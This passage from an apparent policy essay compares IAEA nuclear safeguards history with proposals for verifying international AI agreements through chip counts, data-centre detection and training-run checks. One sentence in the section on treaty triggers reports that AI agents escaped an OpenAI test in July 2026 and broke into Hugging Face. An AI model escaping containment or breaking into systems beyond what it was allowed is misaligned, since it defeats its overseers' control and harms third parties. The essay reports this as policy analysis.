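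In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plants under agency inspection and eventually dismantle them, in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. The agency would have to wait at least five years to see the waste stores. American critics objected that North Korea was being paid to stop something it should never have started. Fischer thinks the deal was worth making if it prevented one country after another in the region from seeking nuclear weapons. The agreement broke down in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and tested its first bomb in 2006.

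The inspectors had proved that a government's declaration was false, which they had never done in Iraq before the war. Their findings put enough pressure on North Korea to bring about a freeze that lasted several years. But the agency could not make North Korea open the two buildings, and the Security Council chose not to. In both countries the agency also relied on the United States for intelligence. In his 2000 essay, Fischer wrote that the effectiveness of safeguards had depended largely on American initiatives and support.

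### The Additional Protocol

Blix told the Board in July 1991 that the agency could find secret programmes if it had information about where to look, access to those places at short notice, and the Security Council's backing. Information and access were easier for the agency to improve than the Council's backing. In 1993 its staff began "Programme 93 + 2", so called because they hoped to finish it in two years.

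The agency could make some of the changes under its existing agreements, and the Board approved these in June 1995. They needed a new agreement for the rest. A committee open to all members met 55 times to draft it, and on 15 May 1997 the Board approved the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol gives the agency:

- a description of every building on a nuclear site, and access to check it
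- access beyond the agreed strategic points in inspected plants
- information about factories that make parts for enrichment plants, and limited access to them, even if they contain no nuclear material

The first of these rights would have covered the other buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors could also make more use of environmental sampling, which means testing dust, water or soil for traces of nuclear work. In Iraq they had taken samples from rivers, lakes and canals. Sampling makes it harder to hide an undeclared plant, since even careful operators may leave particles behind.

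Several European Union governments objected that inspectors might learn commercial secrets and that letting them enter buildings that held no nuclear material could raise constitutional problems. They also complained that the nuclear powers would escape the new burden and that only responsible countries would accept it. The last objection was a good one, because the protocol is voluntary and a government planning a secret programme can refuse it, although refusing may make other governments suspicious.

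The agency also had little money for the new work because its members had long refused to increase its budget in real terms. It hoped to save money on routine visits to ordinary power reactors. Inspection in the Euratom countries had already fallen from about 3,000 person-days in 1991 to 1,200 in 1995, although the closure of some large plants accounted for about 700 of the days saved.

### Iran

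Iran shows what can happen when a country accepts the wider inspections and then withdraws from them. It signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. It last applied the protocol from January 2016 to February 2021, under its nuclear agreement with the United States and other powers, which the United States left in 2018. Iran continued to accept inspection of its declared material, but the agency lost much of its ability to monitor centrifuge production, which it would need to rule out a secret enrichment plant.

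On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, after Iran had for years given inadequate answers about traces of uranium at undeclared places. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed three of them on 22 June. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent when the attacks began. That uranium contained roughly 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

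Iran suspended cooperation by law in early July, and the inspectors left. Some returned in August, but by November 2025 Iran had still not let them into the bombed enrichment plants or let them verify its enriched uranium. The problem was different from the one in Iraq in the 1980s. The inspectors had measured Iran's stock regularly before the war and reported its size publicly, but they could no longer confirm where it was.

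### How much did inspection restrain?

The agency had almost no effect on the American and Soviet arms race during the Cold War. The bank never worked, and the agency had no part in verifying the treaties that limited the two arsenals. But Fischer thinks the agency helped "in a modest way" to end the Cold War by keeping some contact open between the two governments and making international inspection more familiar.

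Its effect on other countries is harder to measure. By 1997 about 50 countries had the technology for a bomb or could quickly have acquired it, but Fischer counted only eight that had nuclear weapons or were close to them, down from 11 in 1985. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had dropped off the list. He attributes most of this progress to political changes over which the agency had little influence. South Africa dismantled its bombs before the inspectors arrived, so inspection cannot have caused that decision, but it did let South Africa show other governments that the programme was over.

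Iraq provides some evidence that inspection deterred diversion, because for ten years the country left its declared fuel alone and spent heavily on secret enrichment plants instead. But Iraq had only enough declared fuel for about one bomb, so it would have needed those plants for an arsenal even if nobody had been inspecting the reactors. North Korea's five-year delay in accepting inspectors suggests that it expected them to be a problem. No comparable test exists for West Germany and Japan, which had much larger nuclear industries. They may have complied because they feared detection, because they depended on American protection and fuel, or because they did not want a bomb.

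## What an AI agency could inspect

In Iran, the IAEA at least knew how much uranium to look for. An agency for AI would also need something to measure. AI systems are software, which can't be weighed as uranium can, but developing the most capable ones takes huge amounts of computing, and that requires physical equipment that inspectors can examine. Most proposals for inspecting AI therefore start with the equipment.

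### Chips, data centres, training runs and weights

The closest thing to fissile material in AI is the specialised chip that developers use to train and run large systems, such as Nvidia's H100. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. An agency could therefore count new chips as they left a handful of factories.

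The chips already in use would be harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They think much of the rest can be traced too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Chips are also easy to carry and have many civilian uses, as Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*.

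Data centres, the buildings that house the chips, use a lot of electricity and need equipment to remove heat. A site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and has an unusually large cooling plant for its size, so satellites can usually find it. A site with 100 chips fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten mention a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. They also warn that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if a government tried to conceal it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground or disguised site on land.

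The number of large sites would be manageable. A 2023 estimate, which its authors thought was probably too low, put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts between 335 and 1,325. The IAEA now carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to AMC Insights (2026), a publication of Uppsala University.

In a training run, a developer feeds data through a model and repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside it, called *weights*. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations (FLOP). Inspectors have to watch a run as it happens or rely on records. They can tell from a plutonium sample when the plutonium was separated, as they did in North Korea, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it was just used for a forbidden training run.

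The training run produces the model's weights, a computer file that may fit on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can use the model. Stealing plutonium shrinks the stock, but a thief can copy the weights and leave the original file in place, so the accounts would show nothing missing.

| Object | Can inspectors count it? | Can they see it from outside? | Can someone copy it? | Can someone hide it? |
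|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | Yes, with some measurement error | No, though they may see the plant that makes it | No | Yes, in bomb-sized amounts |
| AI chips | Yes, one by one | No | Only in a few advanced factories | Yes, especially in small numbers |
| Data centres | Yes | Usually, above about 10 megawatts | Only by building another | Small ones easily, large ones with difficulty |
| Training runs | Only from records or monitoring | Very roughly, from power use | Yes, with the same chips, data and code | Yes, among permitted work |
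| Model weights | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost | Yes |

### Krawec's 24 tools

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) is the most direct comparison with the IAEA. Krawec listed 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses to evaluate a country and looked for an equivalent of each, both for computing hardware and for model development. She then assessed how technically difficult each equivalent would be, whether it would need several governments to cooperate, who would want to use it, and how soon it could start. She does not argue for or against creating an AI agency.

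Krawec groups the tools by whether the information comes from the government, the agency's own inspections, or other sources such as news reports and tips from other countries. In her view, the system works because analysts compare all three. A government that lies in its reports also has to make the lie fit what inspectors and outsiders see.

She examines three tools in detail and rates their feasibility as high, medium and low. She gives the highest rating to an equivalent of the agency's Open Source Information System, a database that collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day and sorts them by country and plant for analysts to check. An AI version could gather model releases, patents and data on chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

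Krawec gives the medium rating to voluntary reporting. Some governments tell the IAEA about things they do not have to report, such as trade in uranium concentrate. AI companies already publish "system cards" describing what their models can do and the risks they pose, and Krawec suggests also including incidents, known misuse and summaries of how much computing the companies used. She gives the low rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a plant. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre.

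These ratings mostly reflect how soon someone could start using each tool, and are a poor guide to how much it would reveal. Krawec considers the hardware list conceptually sound but rates it low because no international body has the power to demand one. Yet it would be the most useful of the three for finding missing chips. The other two depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

Seals and cameras should work on racks of chips much as they do on stores of fuel. Many of the IAEA's other tools measure radioactivity or nuclear material, so an AI agency would need to replace them. It would need new techniques to find out what a chip has computed. Environmental sampling has no obvious counterpart, because computing does not leave traces in dust or river water.

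### A balance sheet for chips

An agency with the power to demand hardware lists could use the same sum that the IAEA uses for plutonium. Suppose a company starts the year with 80,000 H100s, receives 25,000, sells 3,000 and reports that it has scrapped 2,000 broken ones. It should have 100,000 left, but inspectors count 98,000:

80,000 + 25,000 − 3,000 − 2,000 − 98,000 = 2,000 chips missing

At a plutonium plant, a 2 per cent gap might only mean that the instruments were imprecise. Chips can be counted exactly, so the same gap at a company with 100,000 chips means that either the records are wrong or 2,000 chips are missing. The cause could be innocent, such as a failure to record scrapped chips. Teague and colleagues cite a 54-day training run by Meta on 16,384 H100s that stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Many of these interruptions were not caused by broken chips, but if even one in ten had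 ended with a scrapped chip, a company with 100,000 chips would scrap about 1,700 a year at the same rate. Careless record-keeping could then explain most of the gap. A company could also hide a diversion by reporting good chips as broken, so inspectors would need to see the broken chips.

Inspectors would not have to check every chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a register of who is responsible for each chip, with random audits, which would probably be enough because a frontier training run needs so many chips. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chips on the register are missing and inspectors look for 150 chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of discovering that at least one is missing.

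Whether the missing chips matter depends on how much computing a dangerous system needs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a fixed size. The highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest, which is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). This is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much more capable than people. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and the table is based on the assumption that it averages 40 per cent of that during training.

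| Largest permitted run | Proposal | Time 2,000 H100s would need | H100s needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 15 days | 325 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | About 5 months | 3,250 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Two other proposals | 40 years | 325,000 |

Under the lowest limit, the missing 2 per cent is an emergency, because whoever has the chips could reach the limit in about two weeks. Even 325 missing chips, or 0.3 per cent of the stock, would be enough for a forbidden run within three months. To have the same chance of finding at least one of those missing, inspectors would have to check about 920 chips instead of 150. Under the highest limit, 2,000 missing chips hardly matter, because a cheat would need more than three times the company's entire stock to finish a forbidden run within three months.

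The IAEA could settle on 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity because weapons designers knew roughly how much a bomb takes. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and choose a low limit as a precaution, even though some existing models needed more computation than it allows. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The 2,000 missing chips could do that much computation in about two months.

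Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Their treaty would allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If one government had the million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten could not account for, and all were as fast as an H100, it could pass even the highest limit in about a month. Many owners probably hold these chips for ordinary reasons, but an agency would have to establish that before its accounts were of much use.

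Satellites would not be enough to enforce the lower limits on training compute. The smallest site they can reliably detect has about 10,000 H100s, and a site that size could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month.

### Finding out what the chips did

A complete count would still not reveal what the chips were doing. Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, made an early survey of ways to find out and grouped them by the access they require: little or none, the suspected country's permission, or special rules for hardware. The most thorough later study is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which adapts a framework from the IAEA. It divides the job into four checks:

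- the company did the computing it declared
- that computing followed the rules
- the declared data centres did no other large-scale computing
- nobody has a large undeclared data centre

A cheat would choose whichever check was weakest, as Iraq did with its undeclared programme.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to make these checks. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that determined governments could defeat the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work if staff are loyal.

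One of the more promising techniques is to repeat part of the declared work. The company saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors choose some of the intervals and repeat the training for them on computers that both sides trust. If the results do not match, the declaration is false. The computers can be set up to release only a pass or a fail, so that inspectors never see the weights. This is the closest equivalent to a chemical sample in nuclear inspection, although it covers only declared work. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), power meters alone put only a weak limit on hidden computing, but also repeating the declared work makes the limit much tighter.

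Hidden sites are the hardest problem. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored data centre is doing, they can insist on switching it off, but they cannot do that at a site they have not found. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight sets of proposals and found that the proposals concentrate on monitored chips and pay less attention to finding hidden ones. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a census could find most existing chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies own the great majority. But they doubt a census could prove that no government had a secret data centre, since governments may be able to make companies falsify their records. A developer might also spread a training run over many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that no single tool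 would stop a determined government from doing this, but that chip tracking, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work could together expose it.

### Copying and private ownership

The most obvious objection to the nuclear comparison is that software is easy to copy. The usual reply is to control the chips, which developers need to train a new model or to run an existing one for millions of users. Similarly, scientists publicly explained how to extract plutonium in 1955, and the IAEA later inspected the plutonium and the plants.

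This reply is convincing for training but weaker once a dangerous model exists. A government that knew how to extract plutonium still had to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but someone with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and that most of their methods would not detect such use. Scher and colleagues therefore want the limits in place before anyone trains such a model.

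Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments controlled the risky nuclear technology in the 1950s, but this is not a strong reason to reject the comparison. Baker and colleagues would make each government answer for the companies on its territory, as the NPT has done for the electricity companies of West Germany and Japan. If a company broke the rules, its government could report the violation to show that it was probably not involved, and would come under suspicion if it stayed silent. Private ownership does make secrecy more important, because a company's model weights may be worth more to a rival than anything an inspector could learn at a power station.

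### An offence nobody has defined

Nuclear inspectors look for material that could go into a bomb, but governments have not agreed on what AI inspectors should look for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would ideally ban dangerous AI itself, but they think this is impossible for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. They propose checking for large training runs instead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them, but testing what an AI system can do may require an inspector as capable as the system.

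The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich doubts that the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology was ever so clear. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, she writes that most proliferation crises were about where that line lay, and that governments drew it through political, legal and technical negotiation. Her view is supported by the Statute, which left "military purpose" undefined, and by India's 1974 nuclear test, which India called "peaceful".

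Her argument shows that an AI agreement would not need a perfect definition at the start. But the nuclear negotiators argued about purposes while agreeing that a few kilograms of plutonium could destroy a city. AI negotiators would also have to agree on which systems are dangerous, and the limits in the proposed treaties suggest they might disagree widely.

### Better algorithms

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that takes 3,250 H100s for 90 days today would take about 120 in three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computing. The IAEA has never had to cut its plutonium figure by two-thirds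 every year. Good bomb designers can use less plutonium than beginners, but the amount in a bomb has a physical minimum.

If this continues, an agency would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues do not think that would be desirable even if it were possible, so they propose also restricting research on better algorithms. Inspectors would interview researchers and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that these checks could also expose secret research, because a group with only a small hidden site would be tempted to use large monitored sites for its main training runs.

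That reply works only while the final training run still needs a large site, and it would require inspectors to police ideas as well as equipment. Acheson's consultants warned in 1946 that inspectors who knew less than the operators would miss a plant built on a new principle, and an unfamiliar algorithm would be at least as easy to miss. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given AI ability out of reach indefinitely. Their more modest aim is to use inspection to make sure governments understand the newest systems and can prepare defences before many others have those systems.

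## Whether an AI agency should start weak and gain powers later

The IAEA had existed for almost 14 years when its Board approved the model agreement for inspecting a country's whole nuclear industry. Governments that want a similar agency for AI could found a weak body soon and accept a similar wait for it to gain strength, or they could hold out for one with real inspection powers from the start. Most of the proposals they were discussing in late 2026 would create a weak body.

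### Proposals since 2023

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating a new technology, as Roehrlich recounts. *Governance of superintelligence*, which he and two colleagues published that month, proposed an international authority over any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they deployed their models. Companies would start by voluntarily doing some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries would then make it compulsory. In June, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

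*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the usual proposal as an agency that would set safety standards, check that developers followed them and spread the benefits of AI around the world. Some versions would also track chips. Wasil also suggests copying the IAEA's emergency centre so that governments could share information quickly in a crisis.

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, led a group of governments that took up the idea in September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked companies to test their models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together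 "when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not specify the thresholds. Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026).

Three weeks later about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower job. It would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

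In November, governments, researchers and companies agreed on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which provides for a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed and promised shutdown mechanisms. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacked enforcement power.

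| Date | Proposed by | What the international body would do |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman and two colleagues | Inspect, audit and test systems, and restrict their deployment |
| 2025 | Scher and colleagues | Monitor chips, and enforce limits on training runs and research |
| September 2026 | 22 leaders | Set standards, enable verification and convene governments at capability thresholds |
| October 2026 | About 400 scientists | Set containment standards and keep a registry of incidents |
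| November 2026 | Signatories of the Paris Call | No new agency, but a common framework for evaluation |

The agency Altman proposed would have had the power to stop a company from deploying its own model. It is unclear whether the institutions that leaders and scientists proposed in autumn 2026 would have that power, and nobody has yet agreed to create any of them.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

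The United States opposes a global regulator. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices.

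Other speakers at that meeting wanted more. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response. Britain promised to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027.

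Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. After Xi Jinping visited the White House that week, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

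Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The same day, Trump told a summit of Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, in a speech quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

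Neither government has offered to let the other or an international body inspect anything. At home, the Trump administration relies on a voluntary accord that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September. The accord has no formal means of enforcement.

According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the General Assembly was due to hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December to build support for a global dialogue in May 2027. Guterres is leaving office after ten years, so the next Secretary-General will have to decide how hard to push for an agency.

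### The case for starting weak

A weak agency is easier to join. In 1956 Wadsworth could assure Dulles that IAEA members would not have to accept inspection, and the Soviet Union joined and later helped to strengthen the agency. Stubb seems to be reasoning similarly. He would personally like a new UN body resembling the IAEA, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He hopes the United States and China will eventually sign. He and Støre also chose not to ask for a slowdown in AI development.

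Roehrlich gives this approach some historical support. She writes that governments built the nuclear system from the instruments they were willing to agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones available. She is describing what happened and doesn't claim that this order was best. Easy membership also had a drawback, because it put India and the Soviet Union on the Board, where they spent several years trying to block the inspection rules.

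Starting weak would also give inspectors practice. The IAEA's staff learned to inspect at reactors where nobody suspected diversion. Inspectors of AI would have even more to learn, since no agreement between rival governments has used the proposed methods for checking what a chip has computed. A company could volunteer a data centre for trials. Inspectors would find out how often a company's records contain innocent errors, and whether they could repeat part of a training run without seeing the company's secrets.

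Kratsios was arguing for national expertise when he told the Security Council that "you cannot govern a technology you do not understand". *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former official at the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), quotes the remark and answers that an international body with its own technical staff would help governments gain that understanding. That is a good reason to start hiring before agreeing on everything the staff may inspect.

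Founders can also include powers that nobody expects to use soon. The delegates of 1956 gave up almost nothing by accepting Thailand's amendment, which later gave the agency authority for inspections under the NPT. The founders of an AI agency could let any government request inspection of any data centre, chip factory or training run. However, the same Statute's clause on storing nuclear material has hardly mattered. Thailand's clause became important because of the NPT, and an AI agency could not count on a similar treaty.

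### The case against

Some of the IAEA's early weaknesses have lasted. Its inspectors gained access to more places in 1971 and 1997, but the penalties it can impose have not changed since 1956, and stronger action still depends on the Security Council. Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It suspended some of Syria's membership rights in 2021, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council prevented stronger action.

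The chemical weapons treaty also shows that strong initial powers can go unused. It has allowed "challenge inspections" at 12 hours' notice since it came into force in 1997, but no government requested one in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. Strong formal powers would therefore not be enough for an AI agency if using them required one government to accuse another.

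Promotion of AI might also get ahead of control, as happened with nuclear technology when Canada supplied India's CIRUS reactor before anyone had effective safeguards. Poorer countries will want something in return for joining an AI agency, and the leaders who signed the September call promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits. Xi has already proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies. Sharing a medical or farming tool is probably harmless. But an agency or government that gave away the weights of a powerful general model could not take them back after discovering a danger, whereas nuclear suppliers in the 1970s could at least threaten to withhold the next load of reactor fuel.

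While an agency is weak, governments may also build alternatives that they later refuse to give up, as the Euratom countries did. Henna Virkkunen, who is responsible for technology policy at the European Commission, said in October 2026 that the European Union's AI Act was enough to deal with AI systems that escape control. American officials might say the same of the White House accord or their channel to Beijing. These arrangements could provide staff and experience for a later agency, but they also give governments an excuse not to join it.

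A weak agency may also reassure people more than it should. The Soviet Union warned that Eisenhower's proposed bank of nuclear material might do this. A prominent AI agency that can only publish standards could do harm if it makes politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

The argument about time is more specific to AI. Scher and colleagues want limits in force before anyone trains a model that is dangerous even on a small scale. Bengio told the Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", and he and the other scientists who wrote in October thought voluntary commitments were inadequate. If they are right, a weak start is acceptable only if the agency can gain strong powers within a few years.

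### Would the same causes delay an AI agency?

Five things held nuclear inspection back: distrust between the superpowers, a shortage of plants, competition among suppliers, immature measurement techniques and resistance to foreign inspectors.

Distrust between the leading powers is at least as large an obstacle for AI as it was for nuclear inspection. In the 1950s the United States wanted an agency and the Soviet Union obstructed its inspection rules. Now the United States, which leads in AI, objects, and it is trying to keep advanced chips from China. The Soviet Union came to support inspection of other countries, but a similar compromise is unlikely to work for AI. The United States and China dominate AI development, so an agency that inspected only other countries would miss most of the important training runs.

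The IAEA had few nuclear plants to inspect in its early years, but an AI agency would have hundreds of large data centres and millions of chips to account for on its first day. It would therefore lack the IAEA's best excuse for early inactivity. Agreement would also be harder to reach, because AI companies already have expensive sites and valuable secrets to protect.

AI developers compete fiercely, and a country that dislikes one developer's conditions can download an open model from another. But for now, very few companies can make the best AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes taking advantage of this by barring chip exports to countries whose AI regulation an international agency has not certified. The United States used its control of reactor fuel in a similar way in the 1960s. The ban would work against most countries but not against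 the United States itself, and it would lose its force against China if Chinese chipmakers caught up.

Immature techniques justify delaying some kinds of inspection but not others. Inspectors could start counting chips soon, while methods for checking what the chips have computed need more research. The IAEA started with the easier plants, and an AI agency could similarly start with chip counts, as long as nobody took them as proof that the chips were doing only permitted work.

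Companies and governments will probably resist inspectors strongly. A visitor to a data centre might learn how to steal a model worth billions of dollars, and governments use some of the same chips for military and intelligence work. However, some AI companies are asking for international rules, whereas nuclear companies in the 1960s mostly wanted to limit what inspectors could see. At the Security Council, Amodei asked for better verification, and Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. But both were speaking in general terms, and they may become less enthusiastic when an inspector from a rival country asks for access.

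### Twelve doublings

At the beginning of 1957, a commission was planning the IAEA's first programme. The first general inspection rules came four years later. AI capabilities can change a great deal in that time.

The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long skilled people need for it. The tasks are mostly in software. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic put the doubling time of this length at roughly four months. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute found a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires success 80 per cent of the time. But over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

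At the faster rate, the measure would double 12 times in four years (48 months), growing by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. The table shows how much it would grow over other periods taken from the IAEA's history.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling every 4 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee drafts the 1971 model agreement | 9 months | About 5 times | About 2.4 times |
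| Planning of the agency to its first inspection rules | 4 years | 4,096 times | About 116 times |
| Discovery of Iraq's programme to the Additional Protocol | 6 years | About 262,000 times | About 1,250 times |

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could handle tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. Twelve more doublings in four years would bring that to about 65,500 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work by one person. At the slower rate, it would reach about 1,900 hours in the same period, less than a year's work. Both would be large changes, but they suggest very different levels of urgency.

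The faster trend might not last. It rests on a few years of data, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its tasks are too short to test the newest systems. Developers have also improved their models partly by spending more on chips and electricity, and no company can increase its spending a thousandfold. But growth could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. The length of the software tasks a system can complete also doesn't measure how dangerous it is. A system might become able to help with a biological weapon after one more doubling, or still be unable to after several.

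The calculation is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows why the IAEA's way of writing rules would be risky for AI. The Board had to start extending its 1961 rules after about two years because they did not cover large reactors. Limits on AI training could go out of date faster, so an AI agency would need a quick way to change them. For example, governments could let its board revise technical limits by majority vote, without renegotiating the treaty.

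The table also shows that the IAEA was not always slow. The 1971 agreement took only nine months once the superpowers had settled the main political questions. Most of the delay came before that, and a more efficient secretariat could not have prevented it.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

One compromise is to write strong powers into the founding treaty but activate them only after a specified event. The September call proposes something similar but weaker, an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. A stronger treaty could require every government to hand over its list of chips or suspend certain training runs once a threshold was crossed.

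The trigger for new powers could be an incident or a capability. Incidents are easier to agree on, and several occurred in 2026. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But if the trigger is an incident, the agency gains powers only after harm has occurred. According to Biometric Update, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia argues in a paper that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before any reportable incident occurs. He proposes that developers notify a regulator in confidence and assess the risk. He was writing about national law, but his argument also favours a capability trigger for an international agency.

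A capability trigger works only if someone tests the models, so the agency would need access to the most advanced ones from the beginning. Otherwise the company or government with the dangerous model would decide whether to report it, and would have a strong incentive to find that the model was just below the threshold.

Somebody also has to declare that the threshold has been crossed. If governments decide by consensus, the country concerned can block the decision. An automatic trigger would avoid this, but the Soviet Union rejected Baruch's 1946 proposal for automatic penalties. The IPS Journal essay mentions a possible middle way from the OECD's treaty against bribery, under which governments approve reports on each country by "consensus minus one", so the country under review cannot veto its own report. Two rivals could still each rely on a friendly government to object, so deciding by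 a large majority might be safer.

The power to act quickly already exists at national level. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for all users for 18 days. An international agency would not need to shut down models itself if governments had promised to do so when the agency's tests triggered the agreement.

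### A small group first

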